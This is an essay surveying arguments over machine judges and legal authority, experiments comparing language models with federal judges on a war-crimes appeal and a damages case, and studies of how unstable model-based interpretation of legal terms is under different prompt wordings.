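The "hard" problem is whether law that a machine wrote or largely shaped can keep the authority of law made by people. Avery leaves this question open but suspects that law's authority may depend on people having argued about it and justified it to one another. If so, a machine's judgment could match a judge's word for word and still not be law in the full sense. Surgery may be different, since patients may not care whether a surgeon or a robot operates on them as long as the operation succeeds.

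Defining law as something only humans make would be circular, so Avery looks at how people respond to law. He borrows the legal theorist Donald Regan's idea that law has a "halo", a felt claim to respect. He then imagines two identical apples, only one of which strikes you as food and worth keeping. He thinks a reasonable observer might conclude that the other is not an apple. By analogy, a text that does not attract the usual respect may not be law. Avery's own surveys give this some support, since people respected the same ruling less when they learned that a machine had researched and drafted it.

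The analogy is not very persuasive. If someone lost interest in an apple on hearing that it came from a laboratory, we would learn more about the person than about the apple. A court could also preserve the halo by hiding the machine's role, but that would hardly make its rulings more legitimate. Public respect matters because courts depend on people obeying them, but we need a separate argument to establish whether people *ought* to respect a machine's ruling. Avery collects two such arguments from other theorists, one about deliberation and one about moral judgment.

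### Being heard

The argument from deliberation goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a good citizen must know how to rule and how to be ruled. In the twentieth century the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that legal rules are valid only if everyone they affect could agree to them in rational discussion. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale applies a similar idea to individual cases. For him, due process means that one person hears another's arguments and responds to them in good faith.

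Avery gives the example of a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. A machine could process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and return a correct written decision. But the hearing seemed to come with a promise that somebody would listen, explain how her arguments had counted, and take responsibility for the explanation. A machine could answer each of her points, probably at greater length than a busy judge would, but it is much less clear that it could take responsibility for its answers.

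Avery also has an argument about law as a whole. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as democracy and social justice "essentially contested", because people work out what they mean by continuing to disagree about them. If machines wrote the rulings, that disagreement might no longer be between people. This is a good reason to have people decide cases that set precedents, but a much weaker reason to have them decide routine parking appeals.

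Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that a human hearing has much value for its own sake. He points out that in a mass system a claimant may stand before a powerful stranger who discusses her failings in public, ranks her in a hurry and perhaps dislikes her. A machine that does not look down on her might leave her with more dignity. He also suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to the next generation. He is probably right about many real hearings, but the woman with the fine could reasonably ask for a better hearing rather than none.

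### Judging in the first person

The argument from moral judgment comes mainly from Joshua Davis. He holds that moral judgment requires a first-person standpoint, from which someone weighs reasons, endorses some of them and lives by them. Avery connects this with Hart's penumbra, the cases that the words of a rule leave open. In such a case the judge has to treat some consideration as binding on her, and something without a standpoint cannot do that.

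Part of this argument repeats Searle's, and that part would not apply to a machine that really understood. Avery also considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness may be an illusion, in which case machines would lack less than people suppose. He answers that people live as if the illusion were real, treating reasons as their own and accepting blame, whereas AI systems, in his experience, do not even claim to.

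That answer will soon fail, because a developer could easily train a model to say that it takes responsibility. Such a statement should reassure nobody. A judge who decides badly may lose her reputation or, in an extreme case, her office, and she may lie awake over it. Engineers can correct a machine or switch it off, but it is unclear whether the machine would lose anything. If one grants that machines understand, the remaining part of the first-person argument is mostly about answerability.

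### Trading places with the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that whoever judges should be open to judgment in return, a condition they call role-reversibility. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a thief is bound by the same law and could one day be tried under it herself. She can think "there but for the grace of God", and the verdict becomes part of citizens' self-government. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it.

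In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this reason would hold even if machines became better than people in every utilitarian sense. So no study of accuracy could refute it. But if the machine really were better, relying on people to decide would send some innocent people to prison whom the machine would have acquitted, for the sake of everyone else's self-government.

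Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes machine judges on other grounds but does not accept this argument against them. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. A society with human judges may need them to meet this ideal to secure those ends, but a society with machine judges might secure them in another way. Suppose the end is to stop the powerful from applying harsh laws that they will never face. Human judges who were exempt from theft law might well become careless in judging thieves. A machine has no friends to protect, and the legislators who set its rules would still have to live under them.

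Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that equality between the defendant and the person judging him is one of the purposes of adjudication, and that no machine can supply it. This is the central disagreement, and evidence will not settle it. But courts already fall well short of this equality. A judge who is a citizen may order a foreigner's deportation with no risk of being deported herself, and no adult judge will be tried as a child. If it is enough that the judge *could have been* in the other person's position, the argument depends heavily on her imagining herself there, which some judges do badly.

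### The weight of punishing

A related argument holds that punishing people should be hard on the person who does it, because a court that imprisons someone deliberately harms him. The legal historian James Whitman argued in 2008 that the rule requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt began partly to comfort Christian jurors, who feared for their souls if they convicted an innocent man. Jurors with that fear had a strong reason to examine the evidence closely.

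A machine can lighten the burden of responsibility. When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner by firing squad in 2010, one of the five rifles held a blank, so each marksman could hope that he had not fired a fatal shot. A risk score or a draft judgment may give similar comfort to a judge who would like to think that the sentence was not entirely her own. Avery cites a 2025 experiment by Adriana Salatino and colleagues, in which people tended to defer to AI in morally difficult decisions and felt less responsible for the result.

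However, the judge's discomfort does little for the defendant unless it improves the decision, and it might not. A nervous juror may acquit someone who is plainly guilty, and a judge who sentences forty people a week probably gets used to it. Other people could also take responsibility. Huq stresses that humans make many choices while building a machine, such as what it should predict and which data to train it on. He concludes that people who demand a human decision are concerned with timing, and want someone to exercise judgment after the machine has classified a particular individual.

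The timing matters because a minister who approves a sentencing program before it is used can answer in parliament for how it performs across thousands of cases, but may never think about any one prisoner. Those who want judges to feel the burden of deciding want somebody to think about each prisoner. Their argument is strongest for prison sentences and very weak for parking fines.

### Mercy and rules that misfire

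Because rules are general, they sometimes produce results that nobody wanted. Suppose a woman who has lost her driving licence drives her choking child to hospital. A sensible judge might say that the lawmakers would have made an exception for her. Aristotle called this kind of correction equity. A judge who spares a dying man prison for a cruel fraud is showing mercy rather than equity, because the rule fits his case.

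*Mercy in Context* describes mercy as a way to soften general rules when they seem harsh in particular circumstances. Under criminal law, courts mostly examine a person's particular acts and mental states, and they consider other details only as far as the general rules allow. Someone showing mercy considers the person's whole life, including past and present hardship. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum compares this attitude to a novel reader's.

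Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. If a program spared every dying fraudster, it would be following a rule rather than showing mercy, and the next dying fraudster could demand the same treatment as his due.

But that reasoning applies only to programs with fixed rules. A machine that understood people well could read the man's life story and recommend leniency without following any rule. Anyone who denies that this would be mercy must believe that only a fellow human being, or the community whose law he broke, can let him off. Brennan-Marquez seems to have made a more cautious claim in a lecture in February 2026. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the claim, which is that mercy will be "far harder to automate"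 than justice because it is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. This is easier to defend than the claim that automation is impossible.

Huq also objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, by definition, so the hope of receiving it is a poor basis for a *right* to a human decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas offers a partial answer in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders* (2025), which lists mercy, kindness and solidarity among the values that matter even though people do not think they have a right to them. A legislature can therefore have good reason to give someone the power to be merciful, as many constitutions do with pardons, even though no defendant can insist on its use. Huq's objection applies less to equity, because someone a rule catches by mistake has a genuine complaint.

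### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq's doubts extend beyond mercy and dignity. He examines the main justifications for a legal right to a human decision, which European data protection law recognises in some form, and finds that none supports such a right in general.

The most obvious reason for involving a person is accuracy. Huq replies that the law entitles people to a process with an acceptable error rate, not to a correct result every time. He also thinks machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do.

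Huq then discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil made well known. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case suggests that people like her should be able to appeal to a human. Huq asks readers to think also of the "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the machine rightly refused and who appeal anyway. A reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

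A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a machine refuses assistance to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Only 40 of those 100 appeal, because the others do not know how or have given up. Of the 900 people it rightly refused, 180 appeal. If the reviewer decides 80% of appeals correctly, she grants assistance to 32 people who were wrongly refused and 36 who were rightly refused. The number of errors rises from 100 to 104. If she decides 90% correctly, the number falls to 82 instead.

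Yet many people would accept even the first result. In it, 32 people who needed housing assistance get it, but so do 36 people who did not qualify. Huq rightly says that the money for those 36 grants could have gone to someone in need, and in a bail case the equivalent mistake might be the release of a violent man. But we can't use the total to decide how to weigh one kind of error against the other, because that is a moral question.

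Huq would rather repair the system, because a mistake in a database will probably harm others who never appeal. He therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the tool does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of the industry. He also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* puts his idea more broadly, as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. This is sensible, but repairing a database next year would not give Catherine Taylor housing when she needs it. Officials also learn about mistakes from appeals, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose them.

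Another justification is that the state should treat people as individuals. To explore it, Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing. Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistical evidence like the owner's for predictions in decisions such as bail. He accepts that punishing people for past acts on such evidence would weaken deterrence, but says deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's.

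This argument is too hasty. If a court convicts a man only because 90% of people in his situation are guilty, it would have convicted him whether or not he did it. He can complain about that on his own behalf, but his complaint is about the evidence. A human judge who relied on the same statistic would treat him just as badly.

Huq's conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. It covers decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has plenty of past data on, such as bail, parole and welfare decisions. He says that machines should not make decisions with ethical or other normative elements, and that many questions in civil and criminal trials have them. However, he bases this limit on what the technology could do when he wrote in 2020. If machines became good at moral reasoning, his objection would no longer apply, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's still would.

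Other scholars disagree about the right to a human decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines motives for the right that range from accuracy to dignity and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to find other ways to support human agency, because a person "in the loop" is no longer enough. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, by contrast, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common argument that machines are bound to improve on people because people decide so badly. Evidence that people judge badly does not establish that machines would do better, and Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations.

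### Consistency and delay as matters of fairness

Some philosophers think that human discretion is itself part of the unfairness. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or outranks them. A benefit claimant whose income depends on an official's goodwill has reason to flatter him, even if he is kind. If a program applies a published rule, she doesn't have to care what he thinks of her. On this view, automation can bring a society closer to the rule of law.

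Huq gives the example of US federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and one study estimated that a defendant might serve six months longer because he was assigned a harsh judge. Giving judges room for mercy means accepting some of this variation. Judges may have used their freedom to respond to real differences between defendants, a possibility that Huq mentions but doubts. As the park example showed, automation also moves power to whoever writes the program, so the claimant is freer only if the public can see the rules and change them.

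Delay may be the most serious objection to insisting on a human decider. Someone who waits two years for a hearing about her benefits could lose her home before it takes place, and the wait itself is also unfair. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a reported Estonian plan to clear a backlog by having a machine rule on claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge, but the design is still a useful model of what a court could do.

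Nevada planned something similar for unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) recounts that a system would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a result, but a human referee would still review and sign it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would let a referee issue 480 rulings in a 40-hour week instead of 13. But nobody can read the transcript of a contested hearing in five minutes. The agency would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the system, which would give a tired referee a reason to agree. Claimants would get their money much sooner, but the signature would be little evidence that anyone had thought about their cases.

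Another danger is that machines will decide only some people's cases. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a world in which the well-off keep human service and everyone else gets a machine's approximation of it. Governments could fund the courts better, but a person waiting for a hearing cannot. A quick automated ruling with a real chance to appeal may treat her more fairly than the hearing she would actually get.

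### A human decider or a human appeal

A right to contest a machine's decision differs from a right to avoid one. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for the first, modelled on due process. Several of the arguments for human judgment support no more than a right to contest, at least if a person hears the appeal.

The woman with the fine wants someone to listen to her, and Catherine Taylor needed someone to find a mistake. An appeal judge can do both. Appeals are also particularly well suited to mercy, because mercy softens a penalty and the judge can see what penalty the rules have produced. But the judge must have the power to depart from the rule. If she may only check that the machine applied it correctly, she can help Catherine Taylor but not the mother driving to the hospital. Appeals can also let people argue about contested ideas, if enough of the difficult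 cases are appealed.

Role-reversibility requires a human decider from the start, because a prisoner who never appealed would otherwise be serving a sentence that no fellow citizen had given him. The argument about the weight of punishing requires one too, because an appeal judge who asks only whether a sentence was within the permitted range can tell herself that someone or something else chose it. Davis's argument also requires one, but only in cases that call for moral judgment, and Peter's claim to citizenship did not call for it.

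Even role-reversibility may allow a defendant or a debtor to consent to a machine's decision, if they know that a person is available. The law already treats pleading guilty as a defendant's choice, and most American criminal defendants do so and never face a jury. But people who fail to appeal have not necessarily chosen the machine, since many miss the deadline or do not understand the letter. Courts could avoid much of this problem by automatically sending every case that might end in prison or eviction to a human judge.

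## Experiments that give machines and judges the same legal question

If a court lets a machine decide first and a person hear the appeal, it needs to know how the machine's decisions would compare with a judge's. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran made this comparison by giving language models two legal problems that US federal judges had already decided in experiments. Most of the models followed the law, as the experiments defined it, more closely than the judges did, but Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges.

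### A war crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed one of the problems, a simulated appeal, and in 2016 published the decisions of 31 federal judges. They adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, whom an international tribunal convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting the Bosnian Serb forces that committed them. The tribunal's appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Judges disagreed about whether the law requires this. The appeals chamber had treated specific direction as necessary in 2004, but in 2014 it held that specific direction was not required.

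Each judge had an hour to decide alone whether to uphold the conviction, using agreed facts, written arguments from both sides, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. For about half of the judges, the precedent was the 2014 decision, which favours conviction, and for the rest it was the 2004 decision, which favours reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants: Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. A defendant's conduct after the war hardly matters to whether the law requires specific direction, so someone who decided by legal rules alone would treat the two men alike.

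Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, put the appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, with a setting that allows some random variation. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it first summarised them and then decided from its own summaries. Posner and Saran also compared the results with those of 91 law students, to whom Spamann and Klöhn had given the same problem for a study published in 2024. The differences they report imply that each group upheld the conviction at about these rates:

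| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

In the top row, precedent favours convicting Horvat, while his conduct since the war invites sympathy. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. Its typical explanation was that the precedent did not require specific direction, that Horvat had known of the crimes and that his help had contributed substantially to them. One judge who upheld the conviction gave much the same reasons. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, including those who reversed the conviction.

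This gap is less certain than it looks because only about ten judges decided this version, and about four of them upheld the conviction. Sympathy also cannot explain the judges' decisions as a whole. When the precedent favoured Horvat, 83% of the judges upheld his conviction, more than twice the rate when the precedent was against him. Posner and Saran call this result anomalous and suspect that the small sample is the cause.

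GPT-4o also followed precedent less strictly than the top row suggests. When the precedent favoured reversal, it still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. With all four versions weighted equally, GPT-4o agreed with the precedent 61% of the time, the students about 66% and the judges about 42%. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge with good reasons could lawfully depart from one.

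Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version. They also gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o reasonably predicted that these judges would disagree about Horvat too. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide for itself, it upheld the conviction every time, adding moral and practical reasons when it decided as a legal realist.

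Posner and Saran found one instruction that did make GPT-4o respond to sympathy, which was to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar rather than decide the appeal as a judge. They treat the result as a move towards the human judges, although by their own description the model was then harder on the sympathetic defendant.

They also reran the appeal on newer models, most of which could read the full documents. Twelve of the 14 reruns were closer to the students' results than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was some distance from both groups, about as far as one would expect of a model that followed the precedent in almost every run. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant. In one rerun, GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent.

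### A car accident and a cap on damages

Few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran turned next to an experiment on a routine question. In 2017 and 2018 Daniel Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed the damages from a car accident. Gary Rodgers had been driving his friend Beatrice Parker, who was badly hurt. An earlier judge had put her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. (The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019.)

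Klerman and Spamann varied three things. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a rule requires the court to apply the law of the state in which the accident happened. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the friends lived in the other state. Details such as working as a paramedic rather than dealing drugs made either Parker or Rodgers the more sympathetic character. The experimenters counted one answer as correct in each of the eight resulting versions.

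The judges, who had 50 minutes, reached the correct answer 52% of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the full materials and ran each version 25 times. It was right in all 200 runs. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic person to a statistically significant degree.

The judges' wrong answers followed a pattern, though some of the groups are very small:

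| Court | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 |

Judges did worse when the correct answer would cap Parker's damages, and worst when the cap depended on a standard rather than a rule. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought the cap unjust because it would compensate a badly injured woman for only a third of her losses. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both said they were making a public policy exception.

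Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%, but Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the friends lived, which is the right answer in South Dakota but the wrong one in Wyoming. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the newest models in the two papers, and companies have since released stronger ones. Researchers will need harder problems to compare those models, since they cannot improve on a perfect score.

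### Were the judges wrong?

Drawing on legal realism, Posner and Saran suggest that judges who depart from a rule may be preventing an unjust or absurd result, and that the law keeps public support partly because they do. Anyone who would spare the mother who drove her choking child to hospital accepts that judges should sometimes depart from a rule. Posner and Saran do not conclude that courts should prefer GPT-5.

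In their paper on the war crimes appeal, Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided much as the students did and few people think students would make better judges than professionals. The inference is weak, because students might make poor judges for lack of experience in running a trial or assessing a witness, and still might apply a precedent more carefully than a busy judge.

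A simpler explanation is that many judges made mistakes. In the car accident case, 26 of the South Dakota judges chose the wrong state, and 14 of those reasoned that the two friends lived in different states. That became true only when Rodgers moved away after the accident, and the legal test depends on where people lived when it happened. Five of the 14 made this mistake in cases where it imposed the cap, so a wish to do justice to Parker cannot explain their error. Some of the others may have disliked the cap and seized on a bad argument for avoiding it. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. In the war crimes appeal, three of the 31 judges recorded a decision that contradicted their own reasons.

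Some of the South Dakota judges may also have been right. Under the standard, courts must consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, as well as where the people lived. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and Parker's treatment all happened there, and considered the shared home state trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure that this was an error. If it was not, the judges' true score is higher than 52%, and GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota means only that it always chose the most obvious reading. In Wyoming, where the rule leaves little room for argument, ten of 13 judges were correct.

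In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner offered an explanation for the models' formalism. Judges' published opinions justify their decisions by law, whatever else influenced them, so models trained on these opinions learn what Posner calls the "official story" of judging rather than how judges really decide. If he is right, training a model on more opinions will not make it decide as judges do. A model that did decide as judges do would have to give reasons other than its real ones, and Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a machine. It is not obvious why a democracy should accept judges who do the same. A machine that followed the official story would at least decide cases the way judges tell the public they do.

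Each experiment used a single dispute. Repeated runs show how stable a model's answer to that dispute is, but GPT-5's 200 runs covered only eight versions of it. Both disputes came with settled facts, so neither experiment tested whether a model can decide which witness to believe. The judges worked under time pressure, without the clerks and colleagues who might have caught their mistakes.

No judge saw a model's answer, which is the experiments' most important limitation as evidence about human review. Reviewing a machine's answer is a different task from deciding alone. If the judges had replaced GPT-5's answer with their own whenever they disagreed, its score would have fallen from 100% to 52%. But a judge who first read GPT-5's reasons might have noticed her mistake about where Rodgers lived.

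### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have asked models narrower questions than how to decide a case. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom began, on what he called a lark, by having a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes, which matched his own impression. The court decided the appeal on another ground, so the answers did not affect the outcome.

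Newsom was more systematic later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" anyone, which would lengthen his sentence. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but consistently required tangible force, either through contact with the body or through some device. Pointing a gun does not seem to meet that definition. The court nevertheless held that the longer sentence applied, and Newsom discussed the models in a separate opinion.

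In 2025 Joshua Deahl, a judge on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a very hot day. He used the answer as some evidence of common knowledge. His question was about facts rather than the meaning of words, and a model that answers one kind of question well might answer the other badly.

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the fullest case for using models to interpret legal texts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which Newsom cited. They argue that models learn from far more everyday writing than any dictionary editor could read and cost much less than a survey. They want judges to use models alongside their own judgment, and accept that the methods need more testing. Newsom adds that judges can choose whichever dictionary definition suits them and seldom explain their choice, whereas a judge who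 uses a model can publish the whole exchange.

One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is a prenuptial agreement under which millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to an OpenAI model, asked which filing counted, and examined the probabilities it used to choose each word of its answer. At the word identifying the filing, "second" had a probability of 94.7% and "first" less than 1%.

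### How easily the answers change

James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein repeated this test in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They used a later version of the model because OpenAI had withdrawn the original, and found that "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the model phrased its sentence. "First" was twice as likely as "second" when the model wrote about "the first filing" or "the second filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" when it wrote about "the date of" one filing or the other. When they turned the question into multiple choice, the model nearly always picked option A, whichever filing that was.

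They also put Newsom's two questions about landscaping to ChatGPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer. The model first defined "landscaping" and then decided whether it included the trampoline, and chance variations in the definition affected the decision. When the definition ended with the words "other features", for example, the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it, though nobody would think those words changed the meaning of "landscaping".

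More technical methods gave no more consistent results. After Hurricane Katrina, courts had to decide whether the word "flood" in an insurance policy covered man-made disasters. Arbel and Hoffman compared the strings of numbers that models use to represent words, and concluded that it did. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein repeated the comparison, trying a reasonable alternative for each of two technical settings. Of the results from the four combinations, one contradicted the appeal court, one supported it, one was inconclusive and one failed the method's own quality check.

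*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wording on a larger scale. It used 138 short insurance disputes and asked 15 models about each one in nine ways. About 30 people had already given an opinion on each dispute. Some wordings asked whether the loss was covered, some whether it was not covered, and others whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about it. Models reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

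This figure understates the performance of the better models. Many of the 15 models were small, and three gave the same answer to every dispute even under the plainest wording. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as one asking whether the model disagrees that a man is *not* covered. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Even so, in 133 disputes a lawyer could have found a wording that reversed its usual answer.

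With the best prompt wording, GPT-4's answers matched the majority view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one dispute, an artist had filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's answer strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people agreed. The question in the prompt was how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is plainly one, so the answer may have been based on that phrase without accounting for the fact that paint is not water.

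The scoring method may account for some of the inconsistency. Purushothama and colleagues recorded the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" or "no", and they tested no models that reason before answering. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which covers general benchmarks rather than law, attributes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording to scoring methods like this one. Models appeared considerably more consistent when another model judged the meaning of their full answers. However, Purushothama and colleagues compared their method with reading the full answers by hand and found their own more robust.

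Some variation remains even when the prompt is identical. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They had one model summarise the facts and the best arguments, then asked three other models 20 times which side should win, with randomness at the lowest setting. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The early reasoning model o1, whose randomness users cannot turn down, changed its answer on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it. When Posner and Saran later repeated the war crimes appeal with the same settings, GPT-4o gave a different decision in 24 of 100 runs.

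All of these models are now out of date, and GPT-5 was entirely consistent in the car accident case. But that case had a fairly clear answer, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose appeals that had divided experienced judges. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments.

A change of answer in such a case means that chance decides who wins, though it is not necessarily a mistake. A Virginia judge lost his job for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Posner said in his lecture that in a close case he would still want a human to flip the coin, so that people could argue about it. Chance matters in human courts too, as Huq's sentencing example showed, but the loser can at least find out who decided the case and challenge their reasons.

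Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that this instability is not a reliable way to choose which cases to send to a human judge. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on almost 90% of the appeals, although a judge had dissented in every one of them, and its answers agreed with the court's only 53% of the time. The models also tended to waver on different questions, so a case that looks doubtful with one model may look settled with another. Mixed answers are a reason for a judge to look closely at a case, but cases with consistent answers still need a judge's review.

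### What usage cannot settle

Better models may well remove most of the instability. But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term still assumes there is one correct answer. Most critics have attacked only the further assumption that the model can supply it.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that even if a model could predict very accurately how ordinary people understand a legal text, a judge who relied on it would still be making value judgments while appearing only to report facts about language. One of their examples, from before chatbots were used in court, is a 2022 case in which a federal judge in Florida struck down a rule that passengers must wear masks on public transport. The government's case depended on whether masks counted as "sanitation", which can mean either making things clean or keeping them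 clean. The judge searched a large collection of texts, found that "making things clean" was the more common meaning, and held that it did not cover masks.

A perfect model could have measured exactly how often people use each sense, but it could not have established that the more common sense should prevail, or that frequency should matter more than the purpose of a public health law. Pruss and Allen also reject the idea that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law makes a ruling more democratic, since voters elect the legislators who write a statute but not the people whose writing ends up in a model's training data.

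This objection is strong against letting a model settle what a statute means, but weaker against Newsom's proposal, in which the model is one tool among several. If usage matters at all, a judge should want good evidence of it. In a survey about the rule against vehicles in the park, 2,800 people said whether various things were vehicles, and models' estimates correlate with their answers. A judge could reasonably prefer such evidence to her own hunch about how people speak. It would not help her with Fuller's army truck, though, since nobody doubts the truck is a vehicle.

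### Designing the query

An ordinary chat window gives one fluent answer to one question, so the user cannot see how easily another wording might have changed it. An interface for judges could put each question to several models several times, in several wordings and with the options in both orders, and then show how the answers divide. Nine wordings, three models and ten repeats make 270 queries, which would cost very little. Newsom's 30 queries in *Deleon* were a step in this direction, but they all used the same wording.

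Fixing the wording in advance matters even more. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. A court could let each side propose a wording, settle the list before anyone runs it, and publish every query and answer with the exact version of the model. Litigants in trademark disputes already present consumer surveys, which *Generative Misinterpretation* treats as an example of an empirical method that courts have come to accept.

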